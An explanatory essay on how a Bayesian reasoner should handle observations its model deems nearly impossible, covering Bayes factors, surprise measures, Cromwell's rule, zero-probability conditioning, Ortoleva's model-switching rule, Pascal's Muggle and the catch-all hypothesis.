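# How a Bayesian reasoner should respond to observations its model deems nearly impossible

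## Why does an improbable observation not by itself count against a model?

A Bayesian reasoner, which may be a person or a computer program, starts with a set of hypotheses about some part of the world and assigns each a probability that represents its degree of belief. The hypotheses and their probabilities make up the reasoner's model. After each observation, the reasoner revises the probabilities using Bayes' rule. How it should respond is least obvious when every hypothesis in the model made the observation almost impossible.

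In a card game in a village hall, one player reportedly picked up thirteen clubs, another thirteen diamonds and a third thirteen hearts, leaving the thirteen spades in the dummy hand. Futility Closet's *Lightning Strikes* (2022) retells the story and gives the odds of such a deal as about 1 in 2.2 × 10²⁷, as calculated by Horace Norton of University College London in 1939.

Someone who hears this can respond in three ways. They can accept that an extremely rare deal took place. They can drop their model's assumption that the cards were in random order, because a new pack comes in suit order, and two perfect riffle shuffles followed by an ordinary deal give each hand a complete suit. Or they can doubt the report. According to Futility Closet, a misunderstanding or a false report is vastly more likely, although 55 people were in the hall and some of them claimed to have seen the deal.

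Norton's figure alone can't show that the deal in the village hall wasn't due to chance. Any particular deal from an ordinary evening, specified by who held which cards, had a probability of about 1 in 5.4 × 10²⁸, which makes it 24 times less probable than the village hall deal.

### Bayes' rule

The probability of a hypothesis before the observation is its *prior*, and the probability afterwards is its *posterior*. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observation. The *predictive probability* belongs to the whole model: it is the average of the likelihoods, with the priors as weights. Write H for a hypothesis, E for the observation, and P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true. Bayes' rule then reads:

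P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The divisor P(E) is the predictive probability, the sum of P(H) × P(E | H) over all the hypotheses in the set. Since the same divisor appears in the posterior of every hypothesis, it cancels when one compares any two of them. That gives the odds form of the rule:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The last bracket is the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the two likelihoods. An observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by this factor, and the predictive probability cancels out.

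An improbable observation does not by itself count against a model, largely because any factor that scales every hypothesis's likelihood equally cancels when the posteriors are calculated. Suppose that someone who tosses a coin also records the compass direction in which the head on the coin points, to one part in a million, and that none of the hypotheses has any bearing on the direction. Every likelihood shrinks by a factor of a million, and so does the predictive probability, so the posteriors do not change. Anyone can make an event as improbable as they like by describing it in enough detail, so improbability alone can hardly be evidence of anything.

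An observation is evidence only if some hypotheses made it more likely than others did. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, gives the example of a player named Molly who may be cheating. If she is as likely to wear a watch when she cheats as when she doesn't, the watch is no evidence either way. Skillful Reasoning's *Surprising Implications of Bayesianism* notes that a hypothesis can even gain support when its own prediction fails. Suppose one hypothesis gives an event a probability of 80% and its only rival gives it 95%. If the event doesn't happen, the odds shift by a factor of four towards the first hypothesis, because it gave that outcome a probability of 20% and the rival gave it only 5%.

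Probabilities this small are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale. The *surprisal* of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A head from a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, and 20 heads in a row have a surprisal of 20 bits. People also measure Bayes factors on a logarithmic scale, in "bits of evidence". These are easy to confuse with bits of surprisal, but a Bayes factor is a ratio of two probabilities, while surprisal depends on only one.

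### Twenty heads and three candidate coins

A small calculation shows how little an observation's improbability by itself affects the result of the rule. Suppose the reasoner considers only three possible chances of heads for a coin, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and thinks them equally likely. The coin then lands heads 20 times in a row. The likelihood of each candidate is its chance of heads raised to the 20th power.

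| Chance of heads | Prior | Likelihood of 20 heads | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.000000011 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.00000095 | 2.5% |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.0000366 | 97.4% |

The predictive probability of 20 heads in 20 tosses, the average of the three likelihoods, is about 0.0000125, or 1 in 80,000, and the surprisal is 16.3 bits. Most people would by now suspect that the coin has two heads. The Bayesian with only three candidate values for the chance of heads instead becomes nearly certain that it is 0.6, and gives the next toss a 59.7% chance of heads.

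The posteriors don't show whether all the candidates fit the data badly. They have to add up to one, so the candidate that fits least badly gets almost all of the probability. Its Bayes factor over the fair coin is 38, and would be the same if both likelihoods were a billion times smaller.

Distrusting the model whenever the predictive probability falls below a fixed threshold, say 1 in 50,000, would lead us to distrust it after any sequence of 20 tosses. Under this model, no sequence has a higher predictive probability than 20 straight heads (20 straight tails ties with it), and even that probability is below the threshold. An unremarkable sequence of 12 heads and 8 tails in a particular order has a predictive probability of about 0.00000089, some 14 times lower than that of 20 straight heads.

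If we count the heads and ignore their order, 20 heads in 20 flips stands out. Statisticians base formal model checks on summaries like this count, but someone has to choose the summary, since Bayes' rule doesn't determine which one to use.

### Rare and surprising

Card players routinely see extremely improbable outcomes and are rarely troubled by them. A shuffled pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orderings, so whichever one turns up has a surprisal of about 226 bits. Any particular hand of thirteen cards has a probability of 1 in 635,013,559,600, and Econlib's *selective coincidences* remarks that such events happen all the time, mostly without our noticing.

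Improbable propositions can also become believable very quickly. In the essay *Strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu describes telling someone his name. The prior odds that a given person is called Mark Xu are, generously, one to a million. Yet after hearing the name, the listener would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence says the same. That shift requires a Bayes factor of 20 million, or about 24 bits of evidence. Two spoken words are enough because people with other names almost never introduce themselves as Mark Xu.

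The size of the factor depends entirely on that last fact. In a parody reply, *Weak Evidence is Common*, someone is asked whether they are evil and answers "no". Evil people would say the same, so the answer carries about one bit. A commenter on Xu's essay points out that a stranger who gave his name as Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister, would arouse suspicion. The name may be no rarer than many others, but a joker might well pick it. The same commenter quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who distinguishes claims that are merely unlikely from claims that are "fishy". A random-looking order of cards is merely unlikely, but a pack in perfect order is fishy because one would see that order if nobody had shuffled the cards, which is not too improbable.

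Marcello Herreshoff describes a limit to this in another comment there. If one person in a thousand were an identity thief with a perfectly forged driving licence, looking at licences could never make anyone more than 99.9% sure of a person's name. Evidence often raises a claim from one in a million to probable, but much less often from probable to practically certain.

Several writers have tried to say exactly what separates surprise from rarity. An early attempt came from the American mathematician Warren Weaver in 1948. As Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, explains, Weaver divided the probability one should have expected the outcome to have by the probability it did have. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the surprise index of outcome i is:

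Sᵢ = (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …) / pᵢ

The surprise index divides the average probability of the outcome that turns up by the probability of the outcome actually observed. When all outcomes are equally probable, the index is 1 however many there are, so no ordering of a shuffled pack is surprising. Cook contrasts this with the number of legs of a randomly chosen person. Two has nearly all the probability, so the numerator is close to 1 and any other number has a very large index.

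The British statistician I. J. Good generalised the index in the 1950s. His logarithmic version subtracts the average surprisal under the model from the surprisal of the outcome, so an outcome scores zero when it is as improbable as outcomes usually are.

Both indices handle the shuffled pack, but their values still depend on how the outcome is summarized. Suppose a fair coin is tossed 20 times and lands heads every time. If the outcomes are exact sequences, Weaver's index is 1 and Good's is 0 bits, which means no surprise. If the outcomes are numbers of heads, the same tosses give a Weaver index of about 131,000 and a Good index of about 16.8 bits. Both indices also use only the probabilities of the model under suspicion, so a high score can't show whether anything else would explain the outcome better.

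In *Probability and Evidence* (1982), Paul Horwich counts an observation E as surprising when the circumstances C that the reasoner takes for granted make E very improbable, and E substantially lowers the probability of C. Horwich adds that this happens when there is a rival view of the circumstances, implausible at first though not negligible, on which E would be highly probable. Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?*, illustrates the idea with two dice, each rolled ten times. One lands 1642346124 and the other 5555555555. Both sequences have the same tiny probability if the dice are fair, but only the second makes anyone suspect a loaded die.

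One can invent a rival hypothesis to fit any sequence, but a rival made to fit one arbitrary sequence has a very low prior. Baras, for example, imagines a magician who controls the die and loves 1642346124. Suppose the reasoner starts with a 1 in 10,000 credence that a trickster controls the die, and expects a trickster to produce one of the six constant sequences half the time and a random sequence otherwise. Ten fives then have a likelihood of about 1 in 12 under trickery and 1 in 60 million under fairness. The Bayes factor is roughly 5 million, so the odds become about 500 to 1 in favor of trickery. The sequence 1642346124 is just as improbable under fairness, but it is only half as likely under trickery as under fairness, so it favors the fair die by two to one. A magician who loves that sequence is still possible, but the small prior for trickery must be divided among magicians who prefer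 any of the 60 million sequences.

Baras noticed that Horwich's wording contains two accounts: in one, the observation greatly lowers the probability of the assumed circumstances, and in the other, a rival assumption makes the observation probable. Either can hold without the other. Suppose an observation with a predictive probability of 0.001 lowers the probability of the assumed circumstances from 0.9 to 0.5. Their only rival gave the observation a probability of just 0.005, but the rival still gained because this was five times the probability given by the model as a whole. Conversely, a rival with a prior of 0.001 may give the observation a probability of 0.9, but if the predictive probability was 0.01, the assumed circumstances still have a probability of 91% afterwards. The shift in probability matters for deciding what to believe, and a rival can cause one without predicting the observation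 well.

Horwich's critics have mostly objected that his definition misses the ordinary sense of "surprise". Harker (2012) makes this objection in *A Surprise for Horwich (and Some Advocates of the Fine-Tuning Argument)*, as George Schlesinger had earlier. If an exhaustive examination had proved the die fair before it landed on five ten times, we would be more astonished, if anything, even though no rival hypothesis was left. Baras replies that astonishment is different from the need for an explanation, and that the right conclusion in this case is coincidence. That seems correct, and it means that the feeling of surprise is a poor guide to whether an observation counts against a model. In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, Baras and Na'aman go further and argue that surprise, as an emotion, is fitting only when something is both unexpected and significant to the person. For example, people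 don't expect their abstract to have exactly 190 words, but they aren't surprised when it does, because the exact number doesn't matter to them.

Baras's deeper objection is that if rivals count only when their priors are not negligible, the notion of a surprising fact adds nothing to Bayes' rule. Baras treats this as a defeat for Horwich's account, because philosophers had wanted an independent principle for identifying facts that need an explanation before they had any particular explanation to offer. *Introducing an idea*, in the draft of a later book by Baras, concludes that everybody should forget about facts that "call for explanation". A Bayesian can accept most of this. The remaining worry, which Baras raises in passing, is that a reasoner may have good grounds to expect an explanation nobody has yet stated, and Bayes' rule assigns no posterior to a hypothesis that never had a prior.

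### How far the beliefs move

Another family of measures looks past the observation to its effect on the reasoner. Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, proposed to define surprise as the distance between the prior and the posterior probabilities, and the computer scientists Itti and Baldi (2005), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, developed the idea as a theory of what draws the eye. The distance they use is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. In the form now usual, *Bayesian surprise* is:

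sum over all H of P(H | E) × log₂ [P(H | E) / P(H)]

If the observation leaves every probability unchanged, each logarithm is zero, so the total is zero. Doubling the probability of a single hypothesis counts as one unit, which Itti and Baldi named a "wow", according to *Novelty or Surprise?*, a review of such measures.

Surprisal and Bayesian surprise can rank events in opposite orders. With the three candidate coins, 20 heads in a row have a surprisal of 16.3 bits and a Bayesian surprise of 1.41 bits. The mixed run of 12 heads and 8 tails has a higher surprisal, 20.1 bits, but a Bayesian surprise of only 0.23 bits, because it does little to distinguish between the candidates.

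Baldi's example is snow, the random flicker on a television without a signal. Each frame is one of a vast number of equally probable patterns, so its surprisal is enormous, yet snow is boring to watch. When it first appears, it does change the viewer's beliefs, perhaps towards a storm or a child playing with the remote control. A few seconds later the viewer expects snow, and each new frame leaves those beliefs unchanged even though it carries megabytes of Shannon information. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Mutual Information Surprise* with a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit.

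In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) used Bayesian surprise to guide a language model's search for discoveries in 21 datasets. They asked the model repeatedly whether a hypothesis was true, before and after showing it the result of a statistical test, and directed the search towards hypotheses on which its answers changed from mostly yes to mostly no, or vice versa. With the same number of tests, this found 5–29% more such changes than other search methods, and human experts also found about two thirds of them surprising.

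However, the measure is seriously limited as a way to detect a bad model. Wang and colleagues observe that it shrinks as data accumulate, because a single new observation barely changes the beliefs of a reasoner who already has many. Their example is the J particle, which lived far longer than other particles of its class. One such event would scarcely have changed physicists' beliefs about particle lifetimes in general. Baldi had warned that low surprise does not show that a model is good, since the whole class of hypotheses might need major revision.

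The three candidate coins illustrate this. Suppose the coin really has two heads and keeps landing heads. After 100 tosses the reasoner is almost certain that the probability of heads is 0.6, and the Bayesian surprise of each further head is practically zero. The surprisal of each further head stays at about 0.74 bits, below the 1.32 bits that a tail would have. Neither measure is high on any single toss, even though the model still predicts four tails in every ten tosses.

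### How improbable a rival can be

The result changes if the reasoner includes a fourth candidate from the start, a coin with two heads, and gives it a prior of 1 in 10,000. The probability of 20 heads is 1 under this candidate and 0.0000125 under the other three taken together, so the posterior odds favor the two-headed coin by 8 to 1. With a prior of one in a million, its posterior probability would be only about 7%. The break-even prior is about 1 in 80,000, which equals the original model's predictive probability for 20 heads.

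In general, a rival overtakes a model when its prior times its likelihood exceeds the model's prior times the model's predictive probability. Since no likelihood can be greater than 1, a rival can win only if the ratio of its prior to the model's is greater than that predictive probability. For the deal in the village hall, this limit is about 1 in 2.2 × 10²⁷, and badly shuffled packs and made-up stories are both far more common than that. The limit is even lower for the dull deal, but nobody has a rival explanation that makes those particular hands likely. A very low predictive probability is therefore a reason to search for rivals, including ones that seemed too far-fetched to consider before, but it does not refute the model if the search finds none.

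## Can evidence revive a hypothesis that was given zero or almost zero probability?

The prior is a factor on the right-hand side of Bayes' rule, so a prior of zero always gives a posterior of zero:

P(H | E) = 0 × P(E | H) / P(E) = 0

A prior of zero stays at zero after any observation E with a predictive probability above zero. A prior of one is just as permanent, because the negation of the hypothesis then has a prior of zero. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains that odds of 0 to 1 multiplied by any finite Bayes factor are still 0 to 1.

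### Cromwell's rule

Dennis Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, thought it unreasonably rigid to defy all evidence in this way. He proposed that, besides following the rules of probability, when a quantity has only finitely many possible values, the reasoner should give none of them a probability of zero. Lindley named this *Cromwell's rule* after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 wrote to the Church of Scotland asking it to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

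In Lindley's best-known illustration, one should keep a little probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. If that probability were zero, even astronauts who brought back some of the cheese could not change one's mind.

In *Philosophy of Statistics* (2000), Lindley gave the rule a more general form, in which the probability of A given B is 1 only if A follows logically from B. Statements of logic and arithmetic are therefore exempt. Someone who has never calculated the millionth digit of pi may reasonably give a probability of 0.1 that it is 7, and a correct calculation will then change that probability to 0 or 1.

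The example of the coin whose chance of heads is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 shows how much difference the rule makes. Suppose the reasoner again includes the possibility that the coin is two-headed, with a prior of one in a million, and the coin keeps landing heads.

| Heads in a row | Posterior of the two-headed coin, prior 1 in a million | Posterior, prior zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 0 |
| 20 | 7% | 0 |
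| 30 | 93% | 0 |
| 40 | 99.96% | 0 |

The two-headed coin becomes more probable than the other three together at the 25th head. With a prior of one in a trillion, this would happen at the 52nd head, and with a prior of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, at the 449th. Making the prior ten times smaller requires only four or five more heads, so the size of a small prior matters far less than whether it is zero.

Cook describes the difference between a near-zero prior and a zero prior as the difference between a skeptical mind and a closed one, and retells an example from the statistician Jim Berger. A musician who claims to distinguish Haydn from Mozart identifies ten excerpts out of ten. A drunk man who claims to predict coin tosses also gets ten out of ten. Each had a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so by guessing. If the musician's claim had a prior probability of one half, its probability is now 99.9%. If the drunk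 man's claim had a prior probability of one in a million, its probability has risen about a thousandfold but is still only 0.1%. Another ten correct predictions would make his claim about as likely as not.

### Zeros that nobody chose

People usually set a probability to zero by accident, when they choose a convenient model and overlook what it excludes. The three-candidate model of the coin, for instance, gives zero probability to the coin having a 0.7 chance of heads and to any toss depending on the one before.

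Lindley illustrates this with a series of models for a sequence of zeros and ones. The simplest treats each digit as the toss of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, a reasoner with this model still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one. A reasoner who treats the chance of a one as unknown will learn from the 100 zeros, but will not learn to predict a strictly alternating sequence, because half of its digits are ones. A model in which each digit depends on the one before it can learn the alternating pattern, but not a sequence that repeats 011. A model in which each digit depends on the previous two can learn that sequence too, and so on. Each model in the series gives zero probability to the patterns that the next one can learn.

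A reasoner can't detect such a fault by consulting its own expectations. The statistician Philip Dawid proved that every Bayesian is certain of being well calibrated in the long run, which means, for example, that events it gives a probability of 70% will happen 70% of the time. Lindley points out that this is true even of the reasoner who learns nothing from 100 zeros, because that reasoner had considered such a string almost impossible.

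Nobody can calculate with a model that contains every pattern, so Lindley accepted a compromise. The reasoner uses a simple model, including its zero probabilities, and gives the model itself a probability near one, but is prepared to abandon it when unexpected data suggest that this probability was too high. The remaining probability must go to something outside the simple model, possibly a hypothesis that nobody has stated yet.

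### Where zero is unavoidable

If the possibilities form a continuous range, no reasoner can give all of them a positive probability. Suppose a dart lands somewhere on a line. At most ten points can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. So all the points with positive probability could be written in a list, and no list, even an infinite one, contains every point on a line. Lindley's version of the rule for this case is that the probability density should be positive everywhere, so that every interval, however short, has some probability.

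This is enough for most predictions. Suppose the reasoner considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 and starts with a uniform density. After 20 heads in a row, the next toss has a 95% chance of landing heads, and this approaches 100% with more heads. Yet the hypothesis that the chance is exactly 1, as it is for a two-headed coin, starts with zero probability and stays there. A reasoner who takes that hypothesis seriously has to give that single point a positive probability at the start, which is possible for a selected list of points but not for all of them.

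Some philosophers reject the idea that a real possibility can have probability zero, since the dart does land on some point. They hold a principle called *regularity*. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran, 2014) defines it as the principle that a rational agent gives a proposition probability zero only if the agent's own beliefs rule it out. Defenders often use *infinitesimals*, numbers greater than zero but smaller than 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and every other ordinary positive fraction. Mathematicians made such numbers rigorous in the 20th century, and each point on the line could have an infinitesimal probability.

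The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that infinitesimals can't save regularity, the principle that every possible event should have a probability above zero. In his example, someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let p be the probability that every toss lands heads, and q the probability that every toss from the second onwards does. The first toss is independent of the rest, so p is half of q. But both events are endless runs of heads at one-second intervals that differ only in when they start, so Williamson concludes that p and q must be equal. Only zero equals half of itself, so p and q would have to be zero rather than infinitesimal.

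Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument*, disputes the second step, denying that the two events have the same structure. The event that every toss from the second onwards lands heads contains two possible sequences, because the first toss can land either way, while the event that every toss lands heads contains only one. Howson also reframes the argument to avoid this premise and finds that it still fails. In *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, Howson adds that mathematical results much older than Williamson's paper had already refuted the argument.

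Howson's objection seems right, but a defender of regularity who accepts it must give different probabilities to events that are physically alike. If someone starts tossing another fair coin a second after the first, the tosses of the two coins from then on are physically alike. Yet if the second coin's endless run of heads has probability p, the first coin's simultaneous run must have probability 2p. Parker describes a more general form of this problem in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*. If only impossible events have probability zero, moving a set of outcomes without changing its shape can change its probability. For example, suppose we mark a point on a circle, then the point one radian further round, and continue forever. Rotating all the marks by one radian leaves the first point unmarked and every other point still marked. The rotated set lacks one possible outcome, so it must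 be less probable, although the rotation only moved it. Parker concludes that physical laws which are the same at all places and times could not fix such probabilities.

Infinitesimals do little to help with learning, because an infinitesimal prior multiplied by any finite Bayes factor is still infinitesimal. After 30 heads, or even 30 million, the hypothesis's probability would still be smaller than every ordinary fraction. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, argues that endless coin tosses and continuous spinners don't arise in scientific practice, and that ordinary probabilities with "enough" regularity can handle the cases that do arise.

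### Conditioning on an event of probability zero

Textbooks usually define the probability of A given B as the probability of both divided by the probability of B. When B has probability zero, the definition requires dividing by zero and gives no answer. Yet some of these conditional probabilities are obvious. For example, a dart equally likely to land anywhere on a board has zero probability of hitting any particular point. Given that it hit a particular point, it certainly hit that point, and a fair coin tossed in the next room still had an even chance of heads.

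For this reason among others, *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* rejects the ratio as a definition of conditional probability. Hájek's "Four Horn theorem" is meant to show that a better choice of probabilities can't avoid the problem, because under every assignment uncountably many genuine possibilities have a probability that is zero, infinitesimal or vague, or have no probability at all.

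The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi independently started from the other end. They took the probability of A given B as basic, and wrote the axioms for this function of two arguments directly. An ordinary probability is then a probability given only what one takes for granted. Instead of defining conditional probability by division, they used a multiplication rule, which Lindley also includes among the basic rules:

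P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C)

If B has a positive probability given C, dividing both sides of the multiplication rule by that probability gives the usual ratio for P(A | B and C). If B has probability zero given C, the rule becomes 0 = P(A | B and C) × 0, which is true for any value of P(A | B and C). The reasoner can therefore choose that value freely, subject to the other axioms, and so have a definite opinion about what to believe if B happens anyway.

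Popper functions help only when the observation itself had probability zero. If a reasoner gives the two-headed coin a prior of zero, its probability stays at zero after 20 heads, because that run had a positive predictive probability and the usual ratio formula for conditional probability still applies. If the reasoner then turns the coin over and finds a second head, which the model had ruled out, a Popper function can move all the probability to the two-headed coin.

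The axioms also leave the choice of that opinion to the reasoner, and the event alone may not determine it. Lindley illustrates this with Borel's paradox. Suppose someone picks a point at random in a unit square, and we learn that it lies on the diagonal where its coordinates X and Y are equal. If we learned this by measuring X − Y and finding 0, every position along the diagonal is equally likely, and X exceeds one half with probability 1/2. If we measured X/Y and found 1, the probability is 3/4, because points with X/Y close to 1 are more common far from the origin. Lindley concludes that one has to know which quantity somebody measured as well as its value.

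### Choosing a new prior after a shock

Lindley's compromise doesn't specify when to abandon a simple model, or which one to adopt next. The economist Pietro Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, proposed a rule for both. Ortoleva's 2010 working paper introduces it with an investor who chooses her portfolio using a single economic model. Usually she updates its predictions by Bayes' rule. Then comes a financial crisis to which the model had given a very small probability, and she wonders whether she was using the wrong model all along. She proceeds as follows:

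1. She starts with several candidate priors and a "prior over priors", which gives each candidate a probability. She picks the most probable candidate and ignores the others.
2. When news arrives, she checks how probable it was under the prior she picked. If this exceeds a fixed threshold, she updates that prior by Bayes' rule.
3. If it doesn't, she goes back to the prior over priors and applies Bayes' rule to that instead.
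4. She adopts the candidate that is now the most probable, updates it on the news, and uses it until the next shock.

The procedure is well defined as long as there is never a tie for the most probable candidate and at least one candidate gave the news a positive probability.

In the coin example, suppose the agent has two candidates, the three-chance model and a two-headed coin with a probability of one in a million, and her threshold is 1 in 50,000. Under the three-chance model, 20 heads in a row has a probability of 1 in 80,000, so seeing this makes her reconsider. The three-chance model still has 93% of the probability, so she keeps it. If she sees 30 heads in a row instead, the two-headed coin has 93%, so she adopts it and becomes certain that the next toss will be heads. An ordinary Bayesian averages over both candidates and gives heads a 97% chance.

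If that toss then lands tails, the agent has observed an event to which her current prior gave probability zero, so Bayes' rule is undefined. Under Ortoleva's procedure, she goes back to the prior over priors, where the two-headed coin drops to zero and the ordinary coins become possible again. Evidence can thus revive a hypothesis that her current prior excluded, but not one to which the prior over priors gives zero, so Cromwell's rule still matters for the prior over priors.

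If the threshold is zero, the agent follows Bayes' rule whenever it applies and can also respond to events of probability zero. With a higher threshold, her behavior resembles the overreaction to dramatic news that economists have found in real people. Ortoleva also argues that using one model at a time is realistic, because estimating many models takes effort and elaborate theories can overfit the data.

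An agent whose threshold is above zero, however, can violate *dynamic consistency*. An agent is dynamically consistent if learning that something is true never reverses her choice between two bets that differ only in the case where it is true. Ortoleva replaces this axiom with one that rules out only circular changes of mind. If learning A would make the agent certain of B, learning B would make her certain of C, and learning C would make her certain of A, then her preferences must be the same after learning A as after learning C. Ortoleva proves that an agent satisfies this axiom and standard axioms about preferences exactly when she follows the procedure, and that a threshold of zero suffices exactly when she is also dynamically consistent.

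A bookmaker can exploit the inconsistency. Before any tosses, the agent in the coin example would sell for 60 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the 31st toss lands heads, with the sale cancelled unless the first 30 tosses all land heads. After 30 heads, she would buy the ticket back for a dollar and lose 40 cents. To guarantee that she loses money, the bookmaker also sells her, at a price she considers fair, a ticket that pays 40 cents if the first 30 tosses all land heads. She then loses the price of this second ticket however the coin falls. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

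But the guaranteed loss is only about three millionths of a cent, because it equals the 40 cents multiplied by the probability she gave to 30 heads. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, proves more generally that a decision-maker who almost always follows Bayes' rule is vulnerable only to small Dutch books. That seems a small loss to accept for being able to drop a bad model, provided the shocks really are as rare as the agent believed.

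### Priors that no evidence could overcome

A prior can be positive and still behave like zero. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who claims to be a "Matrix Lord" running our world as a simulation and offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) for five dollars. If one values lives in proportion to their number, even a minute probability that he is honest makes the offer worth accepting. The usual practice of giving simpler hypotheses higher priors doesn't prevent this, because a googolplex takes only a few symbols to describe.

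One remedy is a "leverage penalty", which makes the prior for being able to affect some number of people inversely proportional to that number. The prior for the stranger's claim is then about one in a googolplex, so the reasoner keeps the five dollars. The stranger then tears open the sky, and people in the next street scream at the sight. The reasoner admits that the stranger may well be a Matrix Lord, but remains absolutely certain that the stranger won't save a googolplex of people.

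The arithmetic supports this absurd answer. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, and Yudkowsky estimates that the eyes send about a megabit per second. Looking for longer would not help, because the Bayes factor depends on how probable the same experience would be if the claim were false. The reasoner's neurons could have rearranged themselves by accident to produce that experience, and the chance of this is tiny but far greater than one in a googolplex. The possibility of forgery limits what a licence can prove in the same way.

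Evidence can overcome smaller penalties. Yudkowsky estimates that the prior for being one of the few people on whom 10⁸⁰ future lives depend is about 1 in 10⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, which is also the surprisal of one particular ordering of a shuffled pack of cards. A glance around the room can provide that much evidence.

A second story shows why the extreme penalty is hard to accept even for someone who never expects to meet a Matrix Lord. A physicist finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. Her colleague calculates that if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, whose existence depends on what we do now. He therefore applies the penalty, which was meant to protect against swindlers, and rejects the equations no matter what astronomers observe.

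Yudkowsky credits the rationale for the penalty to the economist Robin Hanson. In a world with a googolplex of people, only a handful can be in a unique position to decide the fate of all the others, so a person picked at random is almost certainly not one of them. On this view, the reasoner should ask whether their experiences are as rare as the position they seem to be in. With a googolplex of people, the experiences can't be that rare, because far more people would hallucinate them than would actually be in that position.

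An agent with this prior might still pay. If the torn sky is a billion times more probable when the stranger is honest, the probability of saving a googolplex lives rises to a billion in a googolplex, and the expected number of lives saved is a billion. Yudkowsky finds it suspicious to pay for a promise that the agent is practically certain is false. In his view, someone who gave a claim a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then sees evidence for it with a Bayes factor of 10¹⁰ should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether they miscalculated the prior, rather than settle for a posterior of 10⁻⁹⁰. People with well-calibrated priors would almost never be in that situation, so being in it suggests a mistake.

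Yudkowsky admits that revising a prior after seeing the evidence is incoherent by Bayesian standards. The stranger can object that if seeing the sky torn open would convince the reasoner, the claim's prior must already have been far higher than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky replies that a mind with limited computing power can't work out everything its assumptions imply, and may discover that it assigned a prior wrongly when it sees real evidence, though not when it only imagines it. Like Ortoleva's agent, this reasoner revises the prior after a very unexpected observation, but Yudkowsky gives no threshold for revision and no list of replacement priors, and calls the proposal "a tad underspecified".

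Other replies leave the probabilities unchanged and change how the reasoner acts on them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2017), in *Pascal's Muggle Pays*, calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack". Mowshowitz would refuse to pay before the sky opens, because paying would encourage anyone to make up large numbers, but would pay afterwards, because no swindler would do that much for five dollars. A commenter there argues that it is enough to cap how much any outcome can be worth. The size of the promised benefit then no longer outweighs a small probability, so the reasoner doesn't need an absurdly small prior.

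*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends extreme confidence that the stranger is lying or mistaken, because refusing to hand over one's wallet is obviously not irrational. But the post concedes that a severe penalty on large effects won't stop every reckless gamble, partly because evidence may overcome it. The refusal can be justified without a prior of one in a googolplex, which would also force the physicist's colleague to reject the equations. A limit on value would justify the refusal without that consequence.

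## How much probability should be kept for explanations nobody has thought of?

Lindley's compromise keeps a little probability outside the working model, for hypotheses that nobody has stated. Statisticians and philosophers give this probability to the *catch-all hypothesis*, which *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) defines as the hypothesis that every explicitly listed hypothesis is false. Adding the catch-all makes any list complete, so a reasoner who gives it a positive prior can follow Cromwell's rule without naming every possibility.

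### "Something else"

In July 1959 the American statistician L. J. Savage spoke to statisticians at Birkbeck College in London about using personal degrees of belief in statistics. Savage, Bartlett and colleagues published the papers and the discussion in 1962 as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*.

Savage had said that probabilities, unlike likelihoods, add up to one. George Barnard objected that they do so only if the list of hypotheses is complete, and that it never is, because someone with more imagination or knowledge may later think of a new explanation. Savage replied that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". He said its prior would usually be very small, but admitted that the probability of a result given "something else" was likely to be vague. Barnard thought this admission was fatal. Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for every hypothesis, and nobody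 knows the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else".

Lindley called the objection a red herring. He said a posterior only describes how probability is divided among the hypotheses people have suggested, assuming nothing new turns up. If somebody has a brilliant idea tomorrow, it can be added. M. S. Bartlett replied that this was inconsistent, because the new hypothesis would have a prior of zero one day and a positive prior the next. Lindley answered that the prior had never been zero, because other hypotheses had a probability of ε all along and the reported posteriors were conditional on the remaining 1 − ε. Barnard said that ε could be anything up to 1, and that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance", since mathematicians use ε for very small numbers.

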